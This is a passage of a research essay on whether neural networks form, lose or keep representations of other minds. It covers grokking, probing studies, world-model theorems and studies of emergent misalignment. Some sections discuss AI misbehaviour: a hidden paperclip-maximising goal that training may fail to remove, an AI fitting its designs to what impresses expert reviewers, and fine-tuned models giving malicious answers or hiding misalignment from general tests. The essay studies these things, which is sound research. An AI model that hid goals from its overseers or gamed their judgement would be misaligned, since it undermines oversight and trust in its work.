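This kind of interference requires the useless signal to be active. In the cook that works alone, the signal is inactive, and the risk is overwriting. Solo training changes the shared weights to improve solo cooking. Because no partner ever appears, a change that ruins partner tracking doesn't hurt performance, so no gradient pushes the weights back. Sharing weights can also protect the ability to track partners if solo cooking depends on those weights staying as they are, just as growth with oxygen seems to have protected growth without it in Lenski's bacteria.

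Later work suggests that features normally share neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) separated the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) used weight decay to control how much sharing occurred in toy networks. Strong decay left room mainly for the most frequent features. A model of other minds would rarely be active during training on program code, so under strong decay it would be among the first features lost.

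### The clean-up phase in grokking

There is one well-studied case in which a network visibly clears out something it no longer needs. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, and rather abruptly, becomes accurate on new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues took such a network apart in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A small transformer had to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, and it saw 30 per cent of the possible sums. Training went through three phases:

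1. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorised the answers.
2. Until about step 9,400, a general method of addition formed alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums stayed low, because the memorised part still interfered.
3. Until about step 14,000, the memorised part faded. Accuracy on new sums rose sharply during this clean-up, when the general method was already largely in place.

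Weight decay drove the clean-up. Both solutions fit the training examples, but the general one did so with smaller weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a weight with zero loss gradient halves every 693 steps, so the 4,600 steps of clean-up were enough to shrink it to 1 per cent of its starting size. This decay was about 33 times as fast as at the start of Llama 2's pretraining and 10,000 times as fast as in its reinforcement learning.

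The memorised answers also differ from a disused model of other minds because they were still affecting the output when the network replaced them with a more efficient solution for the same examples. A cook that works alone has no such replacement for its model of partners, because its task doesn't involve them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues came closer to testing disuse in *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (2023). They reasoned that a general method needs weights of a fixed size, while memorising needs larger weights with each added example, so below a certain number of examples memorising needs the smaller weights. They took networks that had already learned the general method and trained them further on a smaller set of sums. As predicted, accuracy on new sums collapsed, an effect they named ungrokking. The networks lost the general method even though it still gave the right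 answer to every sum in the smaller set. A network may likewise lose a model of other minds that is still useful if new training data allow a substitute that needs smaller weights.

### Does gradient descent adjust every weight?

People who discuss AI risk have argued about the same mechanisms without equations. The forum post *No, really, it predicts next tokens* claims that training has optimised every part of a language model to help predict text. In the comments, two participants tested this claim on an extreme case, a model that predicts text well but secretly aims to fill the world with paper clips.

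One participant argued that training would strengthen the parts of the network that predict and remove the useless thoughts about paper clips, because gradient descent adjusts every weight to improve performance.

The other participant replied that if the hidden aim rarely affects the output, its gradients are tiny, and training may end before removing anything. The participant added that large networks have spare neurons, and that the same neurons might serve both the aim and the predictions, so any small change that weakened the aim would also damage the predictions. To show that this was at least possible, the participant imagined a network that runs an encrypted program, in which every small change to the weights turns the result into nonsense.

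The first participant doubted that even this network would be completely stuck, since it could start to memorise the cases it got wrong. But they conceded that an underlying goal might persist if it ever arose, though not that training would produce it.

Gradient descent calculates a slope for every weight, but it does not adjust every weight, because a slope can be zero. In the two-weight example, the encoder stops changing under gradient flow once the readout is gone, and in a cook with no partner neither weight changes. Weight decay does act on every weight, but so slowly in Llama 2's reinforcement learning that training ended well before it could remove an unused representation. The encrypted program is a weaker argument, since its author thought training was unlikely to produce one. Ordinary sharing of weights with computations the output still needs would also protect an unused representation,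 though less completely.

The first participant's concession covers the disputed part of the case for a model of other minds that was once useful. How training could have produced such a model needs no explanation, because the model helped predict what people write. The first participant did not give up the half of the argument that applies to a model that was never useful.

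## Whether models of other agents form when training does not reward them

Networks carry information that their task doesn't require, such as verb tense in Ravichander and colleagues' sentence encoders. They might therefore also model other minds when the task doesn't require it, even though gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss. The kitchen study comes closest to testing this.

### Three ways to train a cook

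Mon-Williams and colleagues compared three kinds of training:

| Partners during training | Could the agent set the partner's job? | How readable was a partner's speed afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many, of varied speed | Yes | Most |
| One | Yes | Less |
| Many, of varied speed | No | Least |

The probes used 4,600 episodes per kind of training. Even for the agents in the bottom row, a probe fitted to their memories at the end of an episode predicted the partner's speed better than a probe fitted to random numbers. For these agents, the researchers switched the partner's job halfway through the episode, so the agents could see how fast the partner was at both jobs.

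An agent that can't direct its partner can still choose its own work. If the partner serves slowly, the agent may do better by serving the soup itself. Taking away control therefore made knowing the partner's speed less useful, but probably not useless, so the bottom row does not clearly show a partner model that formed without being useful. The agent's own speed also mattered. When the researchers made it faster than in the final setup, it learned a way of working that ignored its partner's abilities.

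The middle row is closer to a case of no use at all, because an agent with only one partner gains nothing from telling fast partners from slow ones. Yet its memory held more information about speed than the memories of agents in the bottom row, which surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that training suppresses a signal that varies without helping, as in the two-weight example, but not one that never varies. Nobody has tested this in the kitchen.

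The difference could also be partly luck. For each layout, the researchers trained an agent five times and kept the version that earned the most reward. The 20 runs with each partner all used that version, starting from different positions, so they don't show how much retraining would change the result.

Even without these doubts, the result comes from a single environment and concerns an ability rather than a belief or a goal.

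### Cooks that can't see their partners

In another experiment, the agent received only its own position, the direction it was facing and whatever it was holding. Its partners prepared ingredients with varying competence. The best never acted at random and the worst always did. Averaged over five kitchens and six unfamiliar partners, the blind agents performed as follows:

| Agent | Soups per episode |
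| --- | --- |
| With memory, trained with varied partners | 9.43 |
| With memory, trained with one partner | 5.8 |
| Without memory | 1.08 |

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that a model of the partner emerges even in blind agents. But they report no probe of the blind agents' memories, so the conclusion depends on the agents' scores, which are weaker evidence than probes would be. An agent could score well with a simple habit, such as going for an onion whenever it has just tried the pot and come away without soup. This habit requires memory and works with good and bad partners alike, but it doesn't require estimating how competent the partner is.

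*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which also uses Overcooked, instead trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, from labels that the environment provides. This can improve how well agents play, but it can't show whether the network would have learned to recognise those intentions without the labels.

### Why compare with an untrained network?

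Even networks with random weights pass on some information about their input, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits, and sometimes they pass on a lot. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, before any training. They used pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the network's last convolutional layer could identify each letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

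If a trained network scored 50 per cent on the same test, it would have lost some of the information about the letter that it had before training, because the untrained network scored higher. Comparing its score only with guessing would make it seem to have learned a lot about the letter.

Hermann and Lampinen found losses of this kind. They trained AlexNet and a more modern network, ResNet-50, on images that each had one of several shapes, textures and colours. Each network learned to classify the images by one of these properties, while the other two varied independently of the answer. The property it was trained on became easier to read than before training, unless it had been perfectly readable from the start. The irrelevant ones became harder to read but stayed above chance. (Training included weight decay, which may account for part of the loss.)

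The kitchen study did not compare its agents with randomly initialized networks. The agents that couldn't direct their partners may therefore have learned something about speed during training, or they may only have kept part of the information that random weights would have provided.

Shape and colour are visible in the picture, but an observer has to infer a belief. Hermann and Lampinen's second experiment is more relevant here because one of its features also had to be worked out. They gave a small network lists of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each list encoded an easy feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The second half encoded a hard feature based on exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Noor's beliefs about the milk also follow XOR, because she agrees with a statement about the pitcher if either the statement is true or she missed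 the swap, but not both.

Probes could read the easy feature fairly well even when it didn't help predict the answer. They could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and more powerful probes did little better when it wasn't. The network still kept some of the raw input, and probes could read individual ones and zeros about 80 per cent of the time. By analogy, a network that doesn't need to track other people's beliefs might keep some record of what happened and who was in the room, without working out what anyone believes.

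The hard feature didn't always form when it was useful, either. It matched the answer 90 per cent of the time throughout, but the network relied mainly on the easy feature even when that matched only 80 per cent of the time. People's beliefs about where things are tend to be correct, so the true location is a similarly easy substitute for the believed one. But this network had five layers and learned from 256 examples. A language model sees vastly more data and may learn not to rely on the substitute.

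### Reward doesn't guarantee learning

An agent can also fail to learn a hidden fact that all its rewards depend on. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained recurrent networks on games in which ones and zeros appear one at a time. The agent chooses about half of them, and the rest are random. In one game, the agent wins if the final number of ones is even.

An agent that tracks whether the count is odd or even can win 75 per cent of the time, while one that doesn't wins 50 per cent. The first agent wins whenever it gets to choose the last digit, which happens half the time, and it wins half of the remaining games by luck.

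With a weak reinforcement-learning method, agents won about half their games, and a probe for odd or even did no better than guessing. Five times as much training made no difference. With PPO, the method Mon-Williams and colleagues used in their kitchen experiment, agents won about 60 per cent, and the probe scored 13 to 20 percentage points above guessing. When Allchin trained a network of the same design directly on the correct count, it reached about 46 points above guessing, so the design does not explain the lower scores.

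Games in which different situations never merge into one were especially hard, and the trained agents failed Allchin's test for having learned the hidden state in 86 of 103 of them. This is one independent researcher's work on small networks, and keeping a running count is different from modeling a mind. Still, tracking a partner's beliefs can pose the same difficulty if the only feedback is a reward that arrives long after the events that matter.

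In a harder game, Allchin gave more frequent hints by adding a symbol at every step that revealed the hidden state one time in ten and was otherwise noise. This raised the probe's lead over guessing from 14 to 38 points, and to 47 when the agent also had to predict the symbol.

### What the world-model theorem proves

Most of Allchin's agents that failed to learn the state also earned little reward, which leaves open whether an agent could do well without knowing how its environment works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's choices alone.

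Suppose a cook has an unreliable stove, and we want to know what the cook has learned about the chance that it lights. The extraction works roughly as follows:

1. Give the cook a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It must press the switch 100 times, and it succeeds if it bet on "at most k lightings" and that happens, or if it bet on "more than k" and that happens. It has to place the bet with its first action.
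2. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 100.
3. A competent cook bets on the likelier outcome. If the stove lights 60 per cent of the time, the cook's bet should change from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is around 60.
4. Divide the k at which the bet changes by 100. The result estimates the probability that the stove lights.

If the true probability is P, the error of such an estimate is at most

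√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is the most by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible, as a fraction of the best possible. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.024 for goals of 1,000 steps.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can choose optimally even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show how an agent uses its model, or whether the agent plans with it.

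Richens and colleagues suggest that, because world models support social cognition, simple goals such as navigation might explain how it arose, without any appeal to the demands of living in groups. This goes well beyond the theorem, since an agent could have a perfect model of an environment with nobody else in it and know nothing about beliefs.

### Does the theorem extend to other minds?

The partner is part of the cook's environment. If the partner had fixed habits and responded only to what the cook could see, the theorem would apply, and a sufficiently capable cook would have to be able to predict the partner's actions.

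The theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state of the environment and that the environment's probabilities stay the same. These assumptions don't hold when the environment includes people, because their beliefs are hidden and they learn. *MetaMind* (2026) lists partial observation and adaptive behaviour, along with differing goals, among the reasons existing world models can't support planning among several agents.

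Several papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents with a limited view and to agents that choose partly at random, although the goals still refer to the true state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) covers a setting closer to the kitchen, in which the environment has a hidden condition that stays fixed throughout an episode. The paper doesn't discuss partners, but a partner's speed could be such a condition.

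Suppose that one partner is fast at serving and another at preparing ingredients, and that the kitchen looks the same with either. A wrong order results in one fewer soup. In simplified form, the argument is that an agent within 0.1 soups of the best possible average with each partner can give each of them the wrong order at most 10 per cent of the time. It therefore chooses "serve" at least 90 per cent of the time with the fast server and at most 10 per cent of the time with the other partner. Since the kitchen looks the same, this difference of at least 80 percentage points must come from the agent's memory.

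If one order works well enough with both partners, the argument no longer applies, and the agent's memory need not differ between them. This fits the finding that partner speed was least readable in agents that had no orders to give.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves related results for agents that do well only on average. One of them can be applied to false beliefs. For example, someone might move the onions in two episodes, leaving the kitchen looking the same in both, while the partner sees the move in only one. An agent that reliably predicts where the partner will go has to remember something different in each episode. Such an agent passes the false-belief test on this example, but it may not pass the transfer test, because it could predict just as well from a memorised list of cases.

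The required knowledge can also be crude. If an agent only has to bet on whether its partner will go to the old shelf, its best bet is the same whether the probability is 60 per cent or 95 per cent. Nayebi shows that recovering the probability takes a series of bets at different odds.

None of these theorems shows that an agent will form a model of another mind when its goals don't depend on it. Nayebi states explicitly that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish things that its goals never test. The theorems also don't rule out that an unneeded model forms anyway.

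### Predicting what people write

Other minds are relevant to almost all the text in a network's training data when that text was written by humans. A reply in an argument depends on what its author thinks the other person meant. A recipe leaves out whatever its author assumes the reader knows, and a bug report describes what someone expected a program to do. Even code contains names that reflect a programmer's sometimes mistaken belief about what a function did.

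Mistaken beliefs can matter to the loss even if they are rare. Suppose that when a character in a story looks for something, she looks in the wrong place one time in 20. A network that knows only where the object really is, and that there is one other place she might look, does best by giving the true location a probability of 0.95. Its average loss is then

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.20

Three-quarters of this comes from the 5 per cent of cases where the character is mistaken. A network that also tracked her belief could remove nearly all of it.

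A small-scale example shows how prediction can produce a representation of someone's goals. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the behaviour of agents in a grid world. The agents pursued a series of subgoals, which the training data didn't label. Linear probes could nevertheless read the current subgoal from the transformer's activity, presumably because knowing where an agent is heading helps to predict its next move. (The probes did worse on networks trained for more than 100,000 steps, so a representation can become less readable even while training continues on the same kind of data.)

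Text also gives far more frequent feedback than a game with one reward at the end. Every token contributes to the loss, and some tokens reveal what a person was thinking a few sentences earlier. Allchin's extra symbol gave similar occasional hints, and prediction helped most when combined with them. This makes it more plausible that pretraining produces models of other minds, though it doesn't show how good they are, because a network can rely on the wording alone wherever the wording reveals the answer.

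Almost all of an ordinary language model's abilities to model people were therefore useful at some point in training. Code and mathematics may rarely require these abilities, but pretraining has usually rewarded them already. Testing what happens without that reward would require keeping human text out of training.

### The case for AI without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes a safety case for building AI systems without human models, meaning any learned models of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. This definition is broader than a model of one person's mind, and would include a program that predicts which designs people will approve of. The paper suggests that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

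Besides the risk of manipulation, their main concern is that models of humans make an AI's work harder to check. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transport system, and experts review the result. A design that looks good to the experts probably is good if the AI knows about transport but not about what impresses people. If the AI also knows what impresses people, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the experts' judgement.

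A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of all designs are good, and experts approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of approved designs are good. If knowledge of the experts raises the approval rates to 95 per cent for good designs and 60 per cent for bad ones, only 61 per cent of approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a programming mistake makes an AI pursue the opposite of its intended objective, the outcome is likely to be worse when the objective refers to human preferences than when it concerns abstract puzzles. An AI that accurately represents what people value could also give anyone hoping to influence it a reason to threaten those values. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might even have experiences that matter morally.

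The main reply is that a useful system will contain human models whether or not anyone intends it to. People want only a tiny fraction of the things an AI could do, and picking out that fraction takes a great deal of information about them. Each yes-or-no fact about what they want can at best halve the possibilities, so narrowing a million options to one takes about 20 such facts. A system with enough of this information understands people well, even if no part of it is labeled "human model". Leaving the information out makes the system less useful, and its developers would have to accept that while competitors build systems without such restrictions.

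Kumar and Garrabrant anticipate much of this. They concede that it is unclear how to use a system without human models well, and that even puzzles reveal something about the people who set them. They don't claim their arguments are decisive. They want more research into practical methods that would work without human models, such as measuring an AI's side effects without reference to human preferences.

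The strength of the reply depends on what counts as an implicit human model. A network trained on mathematics problems might learn that the answers are usually neat whole numbers. This reflects the habits of people who set problems, but the network could learn it without representing what any of them believes. Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that it wouldn't compute something as complicated as a belief unless that improved its answers. Designing a transport system requires knowing more about people, such as how long passengers will wait for a bus, though averages may be enough. The reply is most convincing for a system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Someone who asks for a quick way to the hospital expects the system to work out whether she is ill or visiting a friend.

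## Whether models of other agents survive later training that does not call on them

Some post-training, such as practice on mathematics problems, makes little use of what a language model learned about people in pretraining. If the finished model predicts people less well than before, its representation of their minds may have met one of three fates:

- **Erased:** The network no longer computes the representation, even when the input calls for it.
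- **Cut off:** The network still computes it, but it has become inert.
- **Used less:** The network still computes it and can still act on it, but does so more weakly or in fewer situations.

### Telling the three outcomes apart

| Outcome | New probe, fitted after the later training | Changing the representation | Relearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erased | Does no better than on a network that never had the ability | There is nothing to change | As slow as learning afresh |
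| Cut off | Succeeds | Has no effect on the output | Faster |
| Used less | Succeeds | Changes the output, and strengthening it can bring the behaviour back | Very fast, and a different prompt may be enough |

Some cases fall between the rows. In the two-weight network, later training could erase the encoder but leave the readout intact. A probe would find nothing, but the output would still respond if researchers copied in activity recorded before the later training. Retraining would need to rebuild only the encoder.

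One can express relearning speed as a saving:

saving = 1 − (steps to relearn / steps to learn afresh)

In the two-weight network, having one weight intact gave a saving of 95 per cent. For a larger network, the saving depends heavily on which network it is compared with. Suppose a cook that once tracked its partners, and then worked alone, recovers the skill in 50,000 steps, while an untrained cook needs 1,000,000 steps to learn it and a cook that has only ever worked alone needs 200,000. The saving is 95 per cent compared with the untrained cook and 75 per cent compared with the solo cook. The comparison with the solo cook is the relevant one, because part of the 95 per cent saving comes from already knowing how to make soup.

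Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, made this kind of comparison in small language models for two skills, Korean and arithmetic. They trained one network with the skill and a control network without it, then trained the first to imitate the control's outputs until the two behaved much alike. When both networks were then trained on examples of the skill, the first learned it far faster than the control. The imitation training had removed the behaviour but left much of what produced it, even though it actively suppressed the skill, which disuse does not do. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for a model of other minds.

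### Safety training and the attribution of minds

Developers often train chatbots not to claim feelings or consciousness. This could plausibly damage their theory of mind, since claiming feelings and understanding other minds both involve attributing mental states. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested for this damage in three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They compared each model with a version altered to remove most of the effect of its safety training.

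The models rated, from 0 to 10, how much things such as robots, cows and the ocean have intentions, emotions or consciousness, and answered similar questions about themselves. They also took three theory-of-mind tests. MoToMQA has true-or-false statements about characters in short stories, such as "Arthur wanted to help Marta". In HI-ToM, the models read stories in which characters may deceive each other, then answer where one character thinks another thinks an object is. The third test was SimpleToM, which includes the story about mouldy Pringles.

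| Measure | Altered models compared with the originals |
| --- | --- |
| Minds of chatbots | +2.3 points out of 10 |
| Minds of other technology | +2.1 points |
| Minds of animals | +1.6 points |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.1 points |
| MoToMQA | +2.4 percentage points |
| HI-ToM | −4.2 percentage points |
| SimpleToM | +0.8 percentage points |

The four increases in mind attribution are statistically significant, and the three changes in theory of mind are not. The tendency to attribute minds came back without any further training, so safety training had not erased it. Instead, the models had been using it less. (The alteration may also have added something, because the altered models rated everything except animals above the averages from a survey of 500 Americans.)

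The theory-of-mind result does not rule out a moderate difference, since the published p-values imply 95 per cent ranges of about −4 to +9 points for MoToMQA, −9 to 0 for HI-ToM and −4 to +5 for SimpleToM. Altering the models also did not restore them to their state before safety training. If that training had erased part of their theory of mind, switching off its effects would not have brought that part back, and the comparison would have shown no difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence against suppression than against erasure.

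Kim and colleagues examined the pretrained version as well as the instruction-tuned one only for Llama. In both versions, they found directions in the model's activity for refusing harmful requests, attributing minds and theory of mind. In the last layer, instruction tuning widened the angle between refusal and mind attribution from 97 to 122 degrees, as if attributing a mind had become something to refuse. Questions about the physical properties of the same things, such as a robot's durability, showed no significant shift. Averaged over all layers, the relation between refusal and theory of mind did not change. But both directions could have moved a long way while keeping the same angle between them, and the researchers did not compare the theory-of-mind direction across the two versions. They also defined that direction by the difference between right and wrong answers, so it may partly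 represent correctness.

This kind of training still uses theory of mind, because a helpful chatbot has to work out what people mean. The study shows that developers can suppress one habit of thinking about minds without obvious harm to a related ability. It does not show whether that ability would survive training that left it unused.

### Models trained to reason

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is closer to training that doesn't call on models of other agents. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models that write out long chains of reasoning with models that don't. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a pretrained base, but R1 went through much more reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Another, Qwen3-8B, can run with its reasoning on or off.

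| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Qwen3-8B, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HI-ToM | 69.4% | 54.9% | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| ToMATO (conversations) | 78.2% | 74.9% | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| ToMBench (many mental states) | 76.3% | 80.1% | 67.4% | 72.9% |

R1's lower score on HI-ToM need not mean that it forgot how to do the task. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern across the three benchmarks, and it uses the same weights with reasoning on or off, so lost knowledge can't be the cause there. When Qwen's reasoning was cut off after 1,500 tokens and it had to answer, its HI-ToM score rose to 70.6 per cent, higher than in either mode, so it had the ability and the long reasoning was interfering with it.

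Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged deliberation harms social reasoning, but some of R1's wrong responses on HI-ToM may have been cut off before reaching an answer. The study limited most models' responses to 2,048 tokens, roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and R1's errors on HI-ToM cluster at that length. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes the opposite view of reasoning from Gong and colleagues.

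A score that stays high after training isn't conclusive either. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found theory-of-mind tasks on which a model could reach up to 99 per cent accuracy by exploiting accidental regularities. If a model passes such a task before and after training on mathematics, it may have kept only the shortcut.

### Characters that come back

Researchers have better evidence about a related kind of representation, the characters that a language model can play. Much of this evidence comes from emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised set of examples). In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

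Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, reproduced the effect with bad advice on health, law, cars and other subjects, and looked for its cause inside the model:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activity down into features, each active on only a few inputs. Theirs had 2.1 million features.
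2. They picked out the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning.
3. They pushed the model's activity along each feature's direction, and kept the ten features with the strongest control over malicious answers.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers on their test. Adding the feature to its activity, without changing its weights, made 57 per cent of its answers misaligned. Subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. So the persona was still there after OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to be a helpful assistant, and it could still control the output, though GPT-4o used it less.

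The feature probably still had some use, however, because it also responds strongly to prompts that try to make a chatbot misbehave by giving it a role to play. Recognising such prompts would help a model learn to refuse them.

The helpful character came back easily too. Wang and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 17.7 per cent of the time after training on insecure code. Training it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each cut the rate to 0.1 per cent, and the same amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5 per cent. We don't know how much less training the model needed because it had already learned to be helpful. The study had no control network that had never learned this, and the harmful training is a poor comparison because 6,000 examples was the size of its dataset, not the number needed. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*,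 harmful fine-tuning had weakened some features, and strengthening them again corrected the models' misaligned behaviour.

Ordinary tests can miss a character that a model still has after further training. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further fine-tuning on harmless data hid a model's misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment stayed intact on prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

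These characters may come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to the features that control misalignment. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, although fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs written from the same content did. The search identified text from which a model could have learned such characters, but doesn't establish that it did.

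In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a single 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as cautious. Nadaf took the differences in the model's activity as the directions for a persona. Blocking these directions throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also prevented the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Adding them to the model without the fine-tune produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Three attempts to remove the disposition by editing the weights after the fine-tune failed. The persona was therefore present before the fine-tuning, but the directions came from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so they don't show whether the persona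 dates from pretraining.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, fit such findings into a general theory in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They note that a sparse autoencoder trained on a pretrained model usually still works after post-training, as one would expect if most features keep their meaning. They also cite *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which links the Assistant to one direction in a model's activity. Marks and colleagues say the same direction exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can push a model away from the Assistant's end of this direction.

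Marks and colleagues caution that representations a model reuses from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those it builds later. If so, researchers would find the reused ones and overlook the new ones.

### Is a character a model of another mind?

A network can learn to make any sentence sound like a pirate without modeling a mind, but some characters require more than a style. Marks and colleagues give an example in a story partly written by the pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue this kind of story well, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

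The toxic persona feature passes the intervention test, because changing it changes what the character says. It arguably also passes the transfer test, since it affects answers on many subjects. The false-belief test doesn't apply, because malice is a disposition, not a belief. The feature doesn't meet the looser version for desires either, because that requires representing what a particular agent wants, and this feature represents what a type of character tends to be like. It is at most one component of a model of a mind, so its survival doesn't show whether a network can still work out where the villain wrongly thinks the money is.

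A language model plays a character by predicting what that character would say, so for the model, playing a character is nearly the same operation as predicting someone else. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On their view, even a chatbot talking about itself relies on a model of an agent.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence with a fairly small experiment. They would fine-tune a model on code alone, then ask it to play Linda and check whether she still trusts David.

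### Forgetting

Neural networks can lose what they have learned. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other digits and then trained it on adding two, and it quickly lost the first skill. They called this catastrophic interference, though most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found it in language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters fine-tuned on one task after another. Within that range, larger models forgot more. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) says that later training can "degrade or overwrite" safe behaviour from earlier post-training, and that many claims about fine-tuning ignore basic settings such as the learning rate.

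Fine-tuning on code can also make models less consistent at playing characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four large models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The models answered 30 questions about moral values ten times as each character. The researchers measured stability as one divided by the average spread of the repeated answers. Stability fell by 75 per cent on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60 per cent after fine-tuning on secure code.

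Costa and Vicente focus mainly on the gap between these numbers, which they take as a sign that harmful training damages the mechanism for telling characters apart. The second number matters more for the question of disuse. Secure code is harmless and gives a model no occasion to play a tour guide, yet the answers became about two and a half times as variable.

It is unclear how much of this is real loss. After training on secure code, most of the answers that varied moved by only one point on the six-point scale. On a separate personality questionnaire, GPT-4o's stability fell by 57 per cent, but its characters differed from one another as much as before. On the moral questions, however, the share of its answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19 to 48 per cent (73 per cent after insecure code), so the characters had also become cruder. Some of the instability may be general damage from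 harsh training. Qwen3 was trained on the secure code at a learning rate 200 times the one Meta used for Llama 2's reinforcement learning, and the coherence of its ordinary answers fell from 99 to 46 on a 100-point scale.

Costa and Vicente recorded Qwen3's internal activity for 1,000 characters. At the last layer, the activity varied along 10.5 per cent fewer effective dimensions after insecure training than in the original model. About 7 percentage points of that drop were in addition to the change from secure training. Averaged over all 94 layers, this additional drop was only half a point. Most of the change was close to the output, which suggests that insecure training changed how the model expressed its characters more than whether it represented them.

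Other experiments also suggest that much forgetting is reversible. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) recovered some abilities that fine-tuning had seemed to destroy by translating the prompts into another language. They argue that fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat every prompt as an instance of the new task. An unfamiliar language reduces this tendency, so the old ability reappears.

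*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a possible mechanism. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject added a nearly constant bias to a model's activations, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the bias, the model did worse on the subject of its fine-tuning and better on unrelated data. The bias had interfered with other knowledge that the model still had. It mostly disappeared when the fine-tuning data also included some ordinary pretraining text.

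The same work warns against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for models that have had ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. The warning applies to most of the evidence above about characters, both for and against their survival.

### How much reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than training on example answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well by each method, and those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Models forgot more when their answers on the new task had moved further from those they would have given before. Reinforcement learning moves answers less because it strengthens ones the model already gives some of the time, whereas training on examples can teach answers the model would almost never have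 given.

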